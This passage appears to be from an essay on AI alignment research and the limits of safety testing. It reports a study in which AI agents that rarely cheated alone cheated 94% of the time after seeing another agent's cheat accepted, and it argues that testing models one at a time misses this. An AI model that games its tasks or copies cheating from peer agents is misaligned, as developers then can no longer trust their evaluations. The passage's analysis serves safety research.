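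Many copies working together may also behave worse than one copy alone. Sumer Vaid found in November 2026 that cheating spreads among AI agents. Of the agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing another agent's cheat accepted. A developer testing these agents separately would have judged most of them honest. Cheating in an experiment is much less serious than attacking a real person, so the figure may not apply to more serious misconduct. But Amodei's definition requires copies that can work together, and nearly all of the planted-flaw and release tests described above cover one model at a time.

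None of this proves that the methods will fail. NLAs use copies of the model to describe its activations, so they may improve as models do. Nanda also made an exception for a future in which huge numbers of AIs research the problem, because he didn't feel he could predict what they might discover. But developers who relied on that would have to trust those AIs before the methods for checking them were ready.

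More time would help alignment research. Rai reports that in September Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. This is a considerable change for Amodei, who in January had dismissed the idea of a substantial slowdown. Only one delay caused by alignment tests at either company that autumn became public, and it lasted weeks, at OpenAI. That was long enough to replace a model with known faults, but developing new ways to find unknown faults will probably take years.
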